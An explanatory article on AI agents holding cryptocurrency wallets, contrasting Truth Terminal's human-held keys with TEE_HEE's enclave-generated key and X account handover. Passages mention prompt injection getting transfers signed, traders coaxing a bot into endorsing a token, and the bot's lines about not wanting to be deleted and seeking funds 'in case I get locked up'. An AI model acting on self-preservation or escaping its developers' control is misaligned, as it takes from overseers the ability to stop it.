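# AI agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets, and the control their developers kept

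## Private keys, wallets and agents

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose record of payments, the blockchain, is stored on many computers instead of in one bank's database. Spending from an address on the blockchain requires a secret number called the private key. A wallet is the software, hardware or service that keeps the key and signs payments with it. Since 2024, developers have connected wallets to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, publishes AgentKit, an open-source toolkit for giving agents wallets, under the slogan "every AI Agent deserves a wallet". ElizaOS, an open-source framework, offers an agent that issues joke tokens and promotes them. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts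 Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes these products and many like them.

Part of the appeal of giving an agent a wallet is practical, since many errands require payment. Another part is the promise of independence. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the research centre IC3 (the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts), that projects building "agentic wallets" often promise an agent that can earn, spend and survive on its own. They think this promise conflates several things. Separating them starts with the private key and who can access it.

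### One transfer, from key to ledger

On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a new account begins with a random private key of 64 hexadecimal characters, according to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the project's documentation. There are about 10^77 possible keys, so nobody will guess another person's. The software uses elliptic-curve arithmetic to compute a public key from the private key. It then runs the public key through a hash function (a scrambling calculation, here Keccak-256), keeps the last 20 bytes and adds "0x" in front to make the address, which the owner can give to anyone who wants to pay. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public key or the address.

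Creating an Ethereum account takes one line of Python in Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2*. There is no registration, so nobody can refuse to open one. This is important for software, which has no identity documents to show a bank.

*Transactions*, from the same documentation, gives the example of Bob sending Alice one ether, Ethereum's own currency. Bob's wallet software writes a message with Alice's address, the amount, the highest fee Bob will pay and a nonce, a counter that stops anybody from running the same transfer twice. The software then computes a signature from this message and Bob's private key. Other computers can use the signature to check that somebody with the private key for Bob's address approved exactly this transfer. They cannot work out the key from the signature or reuse the signature for a different transfer, such as one of two ether. Users never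 transmit the private key, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Cryptography*, part of a textbook on Ethereum.

Bob's software sends the signed message to the network, where it waits in a pool of pending transfers until a validator, one of the computers that assemble new blocks of the ledger, adds it to a block. At the fee rates in the example, Bob pays a fee of 0.0042 ether on top of the 1 ether he sends. The validator gets a twentieth of the fee, and the protocol destroys the rest. The network later marks the block as "finalized", after which changing it would take an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars.

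Ethereum does not check who signed a transaction, or whether the signer is human. *Transactions* describes the sending account as one "managed by a human", but *Ethereum accounts* is more exact in describing an account as "controlled by anyone with the private keys". A signature made with those keys by a thief or a program passes the same check as one made by the account's owner.

Ethereum also has accounts with no private key. These belong to smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that hold assets and move them according to their code. A contract runs only when someone triggers it with a signed transaction.

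### Why nobody can take it back

If someone sends ether to the wrong address, no central institution can reverse the transfer. Marino and Juels note that banks can often reverse a transfer that went to the wrong recipient. They describe banks as a chokepoint, where the bank or a government can halt a payment or freeze an account. A blockchain has no institution with those powers. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that nobody can change a transaction after it is published, as long as the network operates normally.

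The condition is needed because transfers can sometimes be reversed. Marino and Juels mostly treat them as final, but concede that Ethereum has been rolled back at least once and that some smart contracts contain "escape hatches". More recently, NIST (2026) wrote only that transactions are "difficult to reverse", which is safer. The difference is small for an ordinary payment like Bob's one ether, since Ethereum would not be rolled back to recover it.

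Stablecoins are a bigger exception. A stablecoin is a token that a company issues and tries to keep at the value of a currency, usually the dollar. The best known are Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT. Both companies can freeze their tokens at a given address, and Allen and colleagues note that they do so when sanctions authorities ask. The same survey describes the money behind x402, a standard by which websites charge agents automatically, as overwhelmingly stablecoins. So an agent may well hold ether that no company can freeze and stablecoins that their issuer can, at the same address and under the same key. Marino and Juels point out that money launderers still use stablecoins despite the risk of freezing.

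### Holding the key is holding the money

NIST defines a wallet as software or hardware that stores private keys, derives addresses, presents balances and signs transactions. Coins exist only as entries on the ledger, not in the wallet, and a person has only the ability to sign for them. The documentation in *Ethereum accounts* states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission tell small investors much the same in *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*.

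This makes cryptocurrency a bearer asset, which in practice belongs to whoever holds the object or secret that controls it. A banknote is a familiar example. A bank account is different because the customer has a claim on a bank that knows who she is, so she can replace a lost card by calling the bank. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, applies this distinction to software. Programs normally reach outside services with access codes that the service limits in scope and can revoke, but a private key gives its holder full control of the assets, and nobody can revoke it.

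The owner of a private key cannot change or replace it, so the usual comparison with a password is misleading. SEC staff make that comparison themselves but also note this difference. After a break-in to an online account, the brokerage E*TRADE advises customers to reset the password and revoke any third-party access. After a private key leaks, it advises them to create a new wallet and move whatever is left. The owner has to move the funds before someone else does, because anyone with the old key can still use it.

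A lost private key cannot be reset, so many wallets generate a seed phrase, a list of random words. The owner, or anyone else who reads the list, can use it to regenerate the wallet's private keys.

Unlike a banknote, a private key can be copied, and for agents this is the most important difference between the two. A developer who hands over a key may have kept a copy of it or of the seed phrase, and nothing on the ledger would show this until the developer used it. Anyone who claims that an agent alone controls a wallet therefore has to account for any copies.

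People who keep their own keys have self-custody of their funds. No company can refuse or reverse their transfers, or help them if they lose the key. The alternative is to leave the keys with a custodian, such as an exchange, and trust it to sign transfers on request.

### What an agent is made of

*SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a review of agents that work with blockchains, finds that most of them have much the same parts. A language model takes in and produces text. A planner, often the same model under different instructions, breaks a goal into steps. The memory holds past conversation and facts, which the program feeds back to the model when they seem relevant. The tools are functions the program can run, such as looking up a price or sending a transfer. A separate layer of software handles the blockchain, including the wallet connection, signing and any step that requires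 human approval.

To make a transfer, the program first gives the model a text containing the goal, some memory and a list of tools. The model outputs more text, such as a request to run the transfer tool with a certain address and amount. Ordinary code reads that request, builds the transaction, sends it to whatever holds the key for signing, and broadcasts the signed transaction. The program then saves the outcome to memory and starts the loop again.

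The key is kept in a file, a service or a chip, not in the model, and the agent has some way of getting signatures made with it. The model is a large file of numbers, often running on another company's machines and serving many other customers, and a developer can replace it without changing the wallet. But if one of the agent's tools can open the file that holds the key, the key can end up in the text the model reads, and then in the text it writes. Romandini and colleagues warn that blockchain agents often need access to users' private keys and that this makes the agents a target.

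Agents vary widely in how much signing power they have. The simplest ones in the review only answer questions about balances and need no key. Others carry out explicit orders, and the most ambitious pursue a goal, such as a better return, over many steps. Romandini and colleagues described these goal-driven agents as largely experimental in 2025. In one of the systems that carry out orders, GPT-4o plans the transaction, but the user still approves it in MetaMask, an ordinary wallet program. People might call this an agent with a wallet, although it cannot spend money without the user's approval.

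### Four questions to ask of any agent's wallet

It helps to split "control" into four questions.

1. Who can read the key? Anyone who can read it can copy it, and can then spend whatever is at the address from any computer.
2. Who can get a transfer signed? The agent can, and so can whoever writes its instructions. Sometimes a stranger can as well, by planting text that the agent reads and treats as an instruction (prompt injection).
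3. Who can block a transfer? It may be a wallet company, a stablecoin issuer or a person whose approval the software waits for. It may be nobody.
4. Who can stop the program? Whoever runs the server can, and often the company that supplies the model.

A thief can steal from a wallet without ever seeing its key. NIST counts signing workflows as well as keys among the most valuable targets for thieves, and reports that attackers increasingly try to trick legitimate signers into authorizing malicious transactions. Allen and colleagues point out that administrators can shut down the servers an agent runs on whether or not it has a wallet. A shutdown leaves the assets at their address, permanently if the only copy of the key was on the server and is lost with it.

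In one simple set-up, a developer saves a private key in a file on her server, and the agent's transfer tool reads it from there. *Storing Crypto Assets*, from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, advises against this kind of storage because hackers routinely look for keys in files connected to the internet. But an agent that trades around the clock needs its key or signer connected to the network. The developer, anyone who breaks into the server, and perhaps the agent can read the key and use it to sign transfers. Except with stablecoins, nobody can block a transfer once it is signed. Because the developer has the key, she can switch the agent off at any time and still spend the money.

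In the other set-up, the developer opens an account at an exchange and gives the agent an access code that lets it place orders and make withdrawals. The exchange keeps the private keys, and neither she nor the agent ever sees them. When the agent requests a withdrawal, the exchange either signs the transfer or refuses. It can also freeze the account, by its own choice or on a government's orders. The developer can cancel the access code in the account settings, which locks the agent out without moving the assets. The agent may not have its own address on the ledger because, as SEC staff warn, some custodians pool their customers' assets. If the exchange goes bankrupt, she and the agent may both lose access.

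Either agent could truthfully post that it had just paid somebody fifty dollars, and a reader could not tell from the post which kind of agent it was. But a thief who copies the first developer's file can empty the address without anyone's permission, while in the second case every request to move money goes through a company. Neither agent has exclusive control of its wallet. "The agent owns a wallet" could describe either case, so the claim is ambiguous without more detail.

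Developers, including those who sell tokens to the public in an agent's name, have mostly used four arrangements to manage an agent's private key. In the simplest, a person holds the key and makes transfers for the agent, as the maker of the chatbot Truth Terminal did. In the second, the key is stored in a file that the agent can read. In the third, a wallet company signs for the agent within limits the developer has set. In the fourth, an enclave, which is a sealed area of a processor, generates the key and is meant to keep it from everyone, including the machine's owner.

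## Truth Terminal: a wallet held by the agent's maker

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on X (formerly Twitter). It was made by Andy Ayrey, whom the reporter Burt Helm describes as an artist and web designer living in rural New Zealand. In October 2024 the cryptocurrency press began calling the bot the first AI millionaire, although Ayrey held the key to the wallet that held the money.

### Two chatbots and a third

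Most of the dates come from *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline by the cryptocurrency news company Blockworks. On 19 March 2024 Ayrey launched a side project called Infinite Backrooms, in which two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus talked to each other about the nature of existence. The conversations became strange and often obscene. A recurring subject was "goatse", a shock image that had circulated online since the 1990s. In April Ayrey published a mock research paper, with Claude as co-author, that led to a joke religion about the image.

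He then trained another model on this material. According to Agnew's late 2024 interview with him, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, it was a version of Llama 70b, which anyone can download and modify. Ayrey told her that about 500 megabytes of text had been enough for the model to absorb his way of seeing the world. Pirate Wires (2025) calls the model an accidental product of an experiment in getting models to ignore their makers' restrictions. On 17 June 2024 the new model got its own account on X.

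Blockworks reported that the model wrote the account's posts but Ayrey approved them. Squiffs, a writer for the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant, called the account "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", which is wrong, or at least too strong. Ayrey told Agnew that the model produces alternative continuations of a text, which he calls branches, and that he selects among them and steers towards the ones that seem new. He has also said that the bot writes all its own posts and that he puts no messages into its instructions. Both descriptions can be true, because Ayrey can decide what the public reads by choosing among drafts he didn't write.

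Truth Terminal was barely an agent, because a person approved the posts it wrote. Ayrey told Agnew that it did not fit clearly into the discussion of agents.

### Fifty thousand dollars in bitcoin

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, came across the bot in the summer of 2024 and negotiated with it publicly on X on 8 and 9 July. In *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, Squiffs quotes posts in which the bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security, "in case I get locked up". In another post, the bot asked for a stipend for Ayrey as a token of appreciation.

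Andreessen agreed and sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, worth about $50,000. The Daily Dot wrote that he had sent it "to the bot—or to Ayrey", because outsiders could not see whether or how the bot was using the wallet. Whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. To Helm, the payment appeared to be an attempt to help fund Ayrey's project. In the notes to the podcast episode *Truth Terminal*, by Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), Andreessen's firm describes the payment as a grant to the bot.

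The ledger cannot show which of them is right. Andreessen needed only an address to send the payment, and the ledger shows only that someone with the private key for that address later spent most of it.

### The token that somebody else made

During the negotiation the bot had also proposed a token of its own, but it never issued one. On 10 October 2024 an anonymous developer created Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a token on the Solana blockchain. GOAT is a memecoin, a token that people buy for the joke and in the hope of selling it for more.

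Squiffs reports that traders who had bought GOAT "coaxed" the bot into discussing the token until it posted an official endorsement. The price shot up. On 13 October, Coinlive reported, Ayrey corrected a rumour that the bot had launched GOAT, saying it had only promoted the token. He described Truth Terminal as a study of how memes spread and of what happens when language models produce endless material without supervision, and said it was not a cryptocurrency project.

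The bot received some of the GOAT. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by a company that tracks blockchain addresses, reports that another user on X prompted the bot to create a Solana wallet. The bot replied with an address, and people started sending tokens to it. The article adds that the bot relied on humans to set up the wallet. An address is only a string of characters, so a program that writes text can post one without having the key.

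### From $500,000 to $43 million

Press figures for the holdings differ by a factor of more than eighty, largely because they count different things at different times.

The earliest estimates of the wallet's value are the lowest. In mid-October 2024, Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put the bot's public wallet at more than $500,000. On 15 October, Arkham valued it at about $656,000, of which $635,000 was 1.93 million GOAT and the rest was other memecoins. IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia of cryptocurrency, gives a later figure of more than $832,000. The wallet still held 1.93 million GOAT, so most of the increase came from the token's price.

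None of these figures reaches $1 million. Arkham used "The First AI Millionaire" in its title but wrote in the text only that the bot could be "on track" to become one. With 1.93 million GOAT and little else, the wallet would be worth more than $1 million when GOAT reached about 52 cents. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* (2024) gives a price of about 84 cents on 27 November, which would make the same tokens worth $1.6 million.

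The figures around $40 million cover all the wallet's tokens, not only GOAT. *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin*, an article on the Vietnamese site index.vn, cites data from the analytics service Dune for a total of about $40 million, with only about $1.5 million of it in GOAT. (The article dates this to April 2024, which is impossible because GOAT did not exist until October.) *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025) gives a total of $43 million for January 2025, spread over more than 500 tokens. Two tokens made up about three quarters of that, with more than $25 million in BORI and $7.4 million in Fartcoin, a memecoin whose name had come up in the Infinite Backrooms conversations.

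Most of these tokens were unsolicited. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone promoting a coin could send some to the address, where people watching the wallet would see its name. Blockworks counted over 300 tokens then and thought most of them had no real value. A total like $43 million comes from multiplying each token's last price by the number held, and that price may come from a handful of small trades. Vasileva writes that nobody could readily sell these holdings without "essentially killing the projects" behind them. We don't know how much they would have sold for, but it was surely far less than $43 million.

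### "Managed by me"

On 20 October 2024 the bot misspelled a word. Some of its followers took this as proof that a human was writing the posts, and the price of GOAT fell by more than half. Ayrey replied that language models imitate what they read, and that the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read X. He also said who had the wallet.

Truth Terminal's maker wrote that the wallet was "managed by me" and would pass to a legal entity, "trust or similar", designed to meet the bot's needs. He said he would leave its token holdings alone until there was a transparent process for governing them. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* has the fullest version of his statement. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* and Hoang (2024), in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*, reported the same admission at the time.

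Ayrey also disclosed 1.25 million GOAT of his own, which The Defiant valued at $490,000. He said that other people had given him the tokens and that he had not traded any since the excitement started, because he knew too much about how the bot worked and it would not be fair. Ayrey therefore approved the posts that moved the token's price, held some of the token himself, and kept the key to a wallet that held more of it. Nothing suggests that he abused this position, but his own restraint was the only safeguard.

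Two days later Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, offered the bot a wallet it could control itself. IQ.wiki quotes an earlier post by the bot: "I have no personal autonomy because I have no wallet." Armstrong noted that the bot seemed to have a wallet already, but that its human creator fully controlled that wallet. The bot replied by asking what species someone called Russell was, possibly referring to Armstrong's dog, and traders rushed to buy a memecoin named Russell.

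According to IQ.wiki, Truth Terminal could generate only text and memes, and could not trade or create tokens. Even with a wallet's private key, it would have needed a tool that turned its text into signed transactions to spend money.

### The funds move

On 29 October 2024 someone hijacked Ayrey's account on X. Truth Terminal's holdings then went to new wallets.

A break-in to an X account is a good reason to worry about other accounts, even though the X password does not open a cryptocurrency wallet. The only remedy for a leaked key is to move the assets. Each of the transfers needed a signature made with an old key. A bot that could only write posts could not have made one, so a person either signed the transfers or set up the software that did.

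The transfers a week after Ayrey's statement of 21 October are better evidence of control than any post. He might have exaggerated his hold on the wallet in that statement to reassure worried traders, but only someone with the power he claimed could have made the transfers. Whoever signed them could as easily have sent the tokens to an exchange and sold them. Ayrey had promised to leave the holdings alone, but no technical barrier prevented a sale, and people watching the ledger would have noticed one only after it happened.

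The moves went on for another month. On 27 November Ayrey announced what he called the last migration, to a "globally distributed multisig", CoinGape reported. A multisig (multi-signature wallet) sends funds only when a set number of its keys have signed, such as three out of five. Ayrey published the new address and said that all balances would stay public and that nothing would be bought or sold until there was a clear statement on who governed the wallet.

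A multisig protects against a thief who steals one key and against a single keyholder who takes the money. Whether it also limited Ayrey depended on how many keys he held and whether the other holders would ever refuse him. CoinGape doesn't name the other holders or say how many signatures were needed. The keys were described as "globally distributed", but their holders could have been in different countries without being independent of Ayrey.

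### What the bot could and could not do with the money

In October 2024 Ayrey could at least use the key, and may have been able to read it. Donors could not tell whether anyone else had a copy. After November several people held keys, and if Ayrey had set up the multisig as described, none of them could spend the funds alone.

The bot could only ask for a transfer to be signed. According to index.vn, Ayrey compared the fund to the "trust fund of a child star" and said he discussed spending proposals with the bot. It asked for $1 million to make a film called Goatse Singularity, and for money to "buy" Marc Andreessen. Ayrey said he would consider its requests within reasonable bounds.

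This made the wallet harder for outsiders to get at. Strangers on X had talked the bot into endorsing a token within hours or days of its launch, and Ayrey complained at one point that every branch the model produced was promoting some coin. If the model had been able to sign transfers, the same strangers would presumably have tried to talk it into sending them the money. Because it couldn't, they had to persuade Ayrey or steal the key.

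Before the multisig, nobody could block a transfer that Ayrey wanted to make. Afterwards, the other keyholders could have blocked one if enough of them had declined to sign. The people who had sent tokens had no say at any stage.

Ayrey could also stop the program. He told Agnew that when he first turned it on, it produced lines about not wanting to be deleted and being sad that he switched it off when he finished playing with it. X could have suspended the account, which would have stopped the bot's public posts without changing its model. Neither step would have changed who could spend the tokens.

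### Was it a millionaire?

The case for crediting the bot with the money is that it persuaded people, and a human entertainer who had the same effect would get the credit. Andreessen sent $50,000 after reading the bot's posts, traders bought a token themed on them, and strangers sent the bot tokens because it had an audience. Ayrey says the bot also persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness".

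It is hard to say how much of the persuasion was the bot's own, because Ayrey chose which branches to follow and which posts to publish, and outsiders could not verify how far he steered it. Blockworks guessed that he had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, but its only evidence was that it seemed odd for a bot getting so much attention from promoters to focus on a famous investor. A newsletter by brainwormsusa credits the memes and the money to Ayrey and the bot working together, which seems about right.

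People did everything after the persuasion. An anonymous developer issued GOAT, traders set its price, and promoters sent most of the other tokens as advertising. A human created the wallet and signed for it, and the bot could not spend any of its holdings unless Ayrey agreed. Vasileva's claim that all AI agents have human-controlled wallets was true of this bot, but it is too broad to cover later arrangements.

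A man in New Zealand held tokens worth up to $43 million on paper, which people had sent because of Truth Terminal, a bot he ran. The case shows that text from a language model can attract a great deal of money, but it provides very little evidence about whether a program can hold money itself.

### Whose property?

Being able to sign for assets is different from legally owning them. A thief with a copied key can spend money that still belongs to the victim, and a trustee can sign for money that she must use for someone else's benefit. The ledger looks the same in each case, so who owned Truth Terminal's tokens depends on the relevant country's law.

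Ayrey spoke as if he held the tokens in trust for Truth Terminal, but according to IQ.wiki, existing law treated them as his personal property, which became a problem as their price rose. Vasileva reports that his lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving him with an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. Anyone could send tokens to the bot's public address without asking, and each gift might add to Ayrey's taxable wealth even though he could not sell it without crashing its price.

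He responded by setting up a foundation. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that the foundation would manage the wallets and intellectual property, protect the project from outside interference, and pay for legal and development help. A foundation is typically an organisation without owners that holds property for a stated purpose. Its board makes the decisions, and the law treats it as a person, so it can own tokens, sign contracts and owe tax.

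This solves Ayrey's problem because the tokens can have an owner other than him, and his creditors or heirs would normally have no claim on them. If the board is independent, it can also refuse his requests. The bot's position hardly changes, because it still has to ask people for money.

No legal system is known to let an AI system own property in its own name. Vasileva noted in January 2025 that AI agents were not yet legal entities, and Ayrey's plan assumed this. ChainCatcher describes the foundation as a short-term solution, with an autonomous entity as the eventual goal. Ayrey compared Truth Terminal to a child star, but a child can own property before she is old enough to manage it, and can sue trustees who spend her money on themselves, through an adult if necessary. Truth Terminal has no standing to sue, and no law sets a date when it could manage property itself, as a child can once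 she turns eighteen.

The first big decision about the money came that same month. Ayrey discussed with the project's finance committee how to manage the holdings without upsetting the market. They then sold 15 million Fartcoin "over the counter", which means directly to a buyer instead of on an exchange. Selling so many on the open market could have crashed the price, and the buyer was supposed to hold the tokens for the long term. At the market price of $1.45 on 23 January the 15 million would have been worth almost $22 million, though the price the buyer actually paid is not public. The wallet kept about 5.1 million Fartcoin, worth $7.4 million. (Vasileva's article has 5.1 billion, but this does not fit the price.)

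IQ.wiki says that the proceeds were used to buy more GOAT, which the project intended to keep. Vasileva puts the project's share at around 0.5% of all GOAT, and says that some of the remaining Fartcoin might go on running costs and further development of the bot. The published accounts describe lawyers, a committee and a buyer, but mention no role for the bot in the decision, and the sale did not need its approval to be valid.

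As of October 2026, the autonomous entity still appears to be a plan. There is no public sign that the wallets have since been handed over, or that the bot has its own key or the legal standing to own their contents.

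## A key that no human can read

On 29 October 2024, the day someone hijacked Andy Ayrey's account on X, a bot called TEE_HEE started posting there. Its developers said they could neither log in to its account nor spend from its wallet. They came from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research firm Flashbots. Nous Research's announcement, *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, gave Truth Terminal as an example of the problem they wanted to solve. Truth Terminal's operators might be passing on the model's words faithfully, but nobody else could check.

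"TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave. The developers intended to create the wallet's key inside sealed hardware so that no person would ever have a copy.

### The argument about forgetting

Normally a developer chooses the passwords for an agent's accounts, generates its private key and gives them all to the program. Both she and the program can then post and make payments, and followers can't tell which of them did. Even if she promises not to use the accounts and deletes her copies, she can't prove that she has no access, because she may remember a password or have written it down. She can be shut out only if the passwords and key are generated where she can't see them, and outsiders need evidence that they were. Nous Research concludes that an agent without this evidence is "just a sophisticated puppet".

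The builders are right that a promise cannot rule out every possible copy of a password. But their conclusion about puppets goes too far, because having the only copy of a password is different from deciding what to do with it. TEE_HEE's builders wrote its code, chose its model and made it post every thirty minutes. A program could follow its developer's instructions exactly while using a key she will never see. The argument supports only the narrower claim that a developer who has never had the secrets cannot secretly act as the agent.

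The builders also claim that only enclaves can provide exclusive ownership. The alternative is to split the key into shares that several parties use to sign together, but the builders reject this because an agent needs to store and compute on private data. Alqithami compares the two approaches more evenly in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, writing that an enclave concentrates trust in the hardware and its implementation, while splitting the key spreads trust among the parties. Enough of those parties together could spend the agent's money, though none could do so alone.

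### Inside the enclave

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of every program running on it. An enclave is meant to prevent this. Allen and colleagues note that most phones have one, which protects data such as that used for face recognition. TEE_HEE used Intel TDX, which seals off an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The builders ran it with Dstack, a framework from the company Phala. The virtual machine had no administrator login, and the builders said that an administrator could only shut it down.

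Creating the wallet was easy. The program inside the enclave generated a private key, and its code never sent the key to an outside service. No company had to approve the account or change its systems.

Ordinary software can hide a key from the language model, but on an ordinary server the owner can still read it. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes how ElizaOS keeps private keys in plugins, separate modules that each handle one task. The Ethereum plugin holds the Ethereum key, and the model never sees it. This separation held up in the paper's experiments.

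### Why the X account was harder

An X account is a record on X's computers, and X gives people several ways to get back into their accounts. A developer could regain access through a password reset, a phone number, a connected app or a browser that was still logged in, so TEE_HEE's builders had to block all of these routes.

They gave the enclave the login details for an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery address. The program used a browser to check that no recovery option was set, then replaced the email password with one it had generated. It changed the X password in the same way and linked the X account to that email address. It also removed phone numbers and connected apps and ended all open sessions. Finally, it obtained an access token, a code that let it post without the browser.

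*TEE-enabled Social Games* describes a looser arrangement that Teleport had tried earlier, in an experiment called Bobu's Magic Show. An enclave generated an Ethereum key and had permission to post on X. People could withdraw that permission in X's settings at any time, and could delete the posts.

X still controlled TEE_HEE's account even after the full handover. *Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, by Dead Chain (aka Ethereum) Anonymous User, reports that X suspended the account for six days after someone reported it. The author was promoting a rival bot's token, so this account of events calls for some caution, but X does suspend bots. According to The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025), X suspended a trading agent called Bankr in October 2025 and restored it within hours, while the messaging service Telegram kept its own suspension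 in place. Keeping a password secret does not protect an account from the company that runs it, whereas ether has no such company behind it.

### What an outsider has to check

TEE_HEE's builders offered a remote attestation as evidence. This is a certificate, also called a quote, that the processor signs with a key traceable to Intel. It contains a hash of the virtual machine's contents and settings (a short fingerprint that changes if they do), details of the hardware's configuration, and a field that the program fills in. TEE_HEE's program changed the password, then immediately requested a quote with the name of its X account in this field. If the program was the published one, a quote with that name in it could exist only after the handover.

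To rely on this, an outsider has to obtain the code, read it and confirm that it matches the hash. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* explains how. Phala supplied the framework, so it had an interest in the result, but the article is fairly open about the gaps. The outsider has to establish that the enclave is genuine, that it started from a known disk image, that the image has no backdoor, and that only the right program ran afterwards.

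The last check uses a register that works as a running log. It starts as 48 bytes of zeros. Each time the machine records a component x, it replaces the register's value m with SHA-384(m ‖ x), where SHA-384 is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings of data. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so dropping or reordering an entry would change the final result. TEE_HEE's log had three entries, for the file system, the application's configuration and a certificate. Phala repeated the calculation and got the same value as in the quote.

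Other checks were weaker. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the disk image from its source code, so they had to inspect the finished image for backdoors. Phala writes that three further registers cover the start of the operating system, but two of them contain only zeros in the decoded quote it prints, apparently because nothing was recorded in them. There may be an innocent reason, such as the startup having been measured elsewhere, but an outsider would need to know it, and the article does not give one.

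The builders could not publish the configuration file, which named the program to run, because it also contained passwords for outside services. Phala instead produced a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof showed that the secret file had the right hash and that one line named the right program. The other lines stayed hidden, so outsiders had to trust that they did nothing unexpected.

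According to Phala's timeline, the builders announced the bot at 4:11 p.m. Pacific time and released all the code at 7:19. Until then, outsiders could not carry out the full check. At 4:45, before the code was released, someone launched a token called TEE, and Phala reports that its nominal value reached $45 million. The builders denied any connection with tokens. Phala claims that the attestation makes it easy to verify that the agent had no link to TEE. An attestation can show that the agent's code doesn't issue tokens, but it can't show what people did from other wallets.

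### What the builders kept

The handover of the X account was temporary. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account credentials to a log that the administrator could read. The administrator could then take the account back or pass it to another AI. The project's description, copied on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, lists irreversible transfer of control as a requirement for true autonomy. It also lists the seven-day recovery as a security feature, even though the recovery makes the transfer reversible.

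The timed release also limits what the attestation can show. The program produced the quote at the handover, and the quote did not change when the password was released. Someone who checked it on 6 November would have found the same match as someone who checked on 30 October, even though the administrator could have had the password by the later date. The person checking would have known this only from reading about the timed release in the code or the announcement.

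The announcement says that the Ethereum private key never leaves the enclave. It does not mention releasing the key along with the account credentials.

The builders could also switch the agent off. They wrote that they could "simply pull the power plug" on the single machine running it.

TEE_HEE also depended on an outside company for its language model. Its memory and control program ran in the enclave, but the program sent its text to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models run by many companies. The builders said openly that they trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Without having the key, someone at OpenRouter or at the company running the model could have replaced the replies that the program acted on. TEE_HEE's attestation could not detect this.

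Developers can now close this gap by running the model in an enclave as well. Allen and colleagues report that NVIDIA made this generally available on its H100 chips in June 2024. The enclave slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all. Several companies sell access to models run this way.

### Losing the money and keeping the switch

Suppose someone had sent ten ether to TEE_HEE's address in its first week. If the enclave worked as intended, nobody could read the key. The program could sign a transfer, and anyone who influenced the model's text might have been able to get one signed, including OpenRouter and perhaps strangers whose posts the program read. Nobody could block a transfer of ether once the program had signed and sent it. The builders could still shut the enclave down, and if its memory held the only copy of the key, the ten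 ether would then stay at the address permanently.

A developer can lose all access to an agent's money and still be able to stop the agent, but she can't recover the money. A developer who has the key can empty the wallet before turning the agent off. TEE_HEE's builders didn't have the key, so turning it off would have destroyed whatever people had sent. Losing ten ether would be unfortunate, but the prospect of losing a few million dollars might make a developer wait when she ought to act.

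The wallet could survive a restart if the program saved an encrypted copy of the key that only the same program in an enclave could open, though restarts cause other problems. Teleport's earlier experiment stored its key in a sealed file of this kind. The announcement of TEE_HEE doesn't mention one.

### Restarts and second copies

Whoever runs the machine can interrupt an enclave and restart it from an earlier saved state, which Allen and colleagues call a rollback attack. The agent loses every memory formed since the save, and the operator can feed it different information the second time. An operator who dislikes what the agent does can go back and try again. The operator never sees the key, but gains a power similar to the one Ayrey had when he chose among Truth Terminal's drafts.

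In a forking attack, the operator gives the restored agent different inputs from those in the original run, creating contradictory versions of its memory. The ledger limits the harm to the wallet, because two copies with the same key cannot spend the same ether twice and restoring an agent does not undo a payment it has already made. The agent's other memories have no such protection unless the developer adds it.

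Some systems have enclaves on different machines keep a shared count of updates, so that a restored copy can tell that its memory is out of date. A blockchain can serve the same purpose, but this protection is easy to get wrong. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes a new way to clone enclaves on each of three enclave-based blockchains, Ten, Phala and the Secret Network. The Phala case concerned its blockchain and is not evidence that anyone could have cloned TEE_HEE, but it does suggest that developers cannot assume a blockchain will solve the problem.

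### Trusting the chip

All of this assumes that the enclave keeps its contents secret. Allen and colleagues explain why it might not in their IC3 survey, which one of TEE_HEE's creators helped to write. The announcement credits socrates1024, which is the X handle of Andrew Miller of Teleport and IC3, according to the notes to a podcast interview by Sina Habibian.

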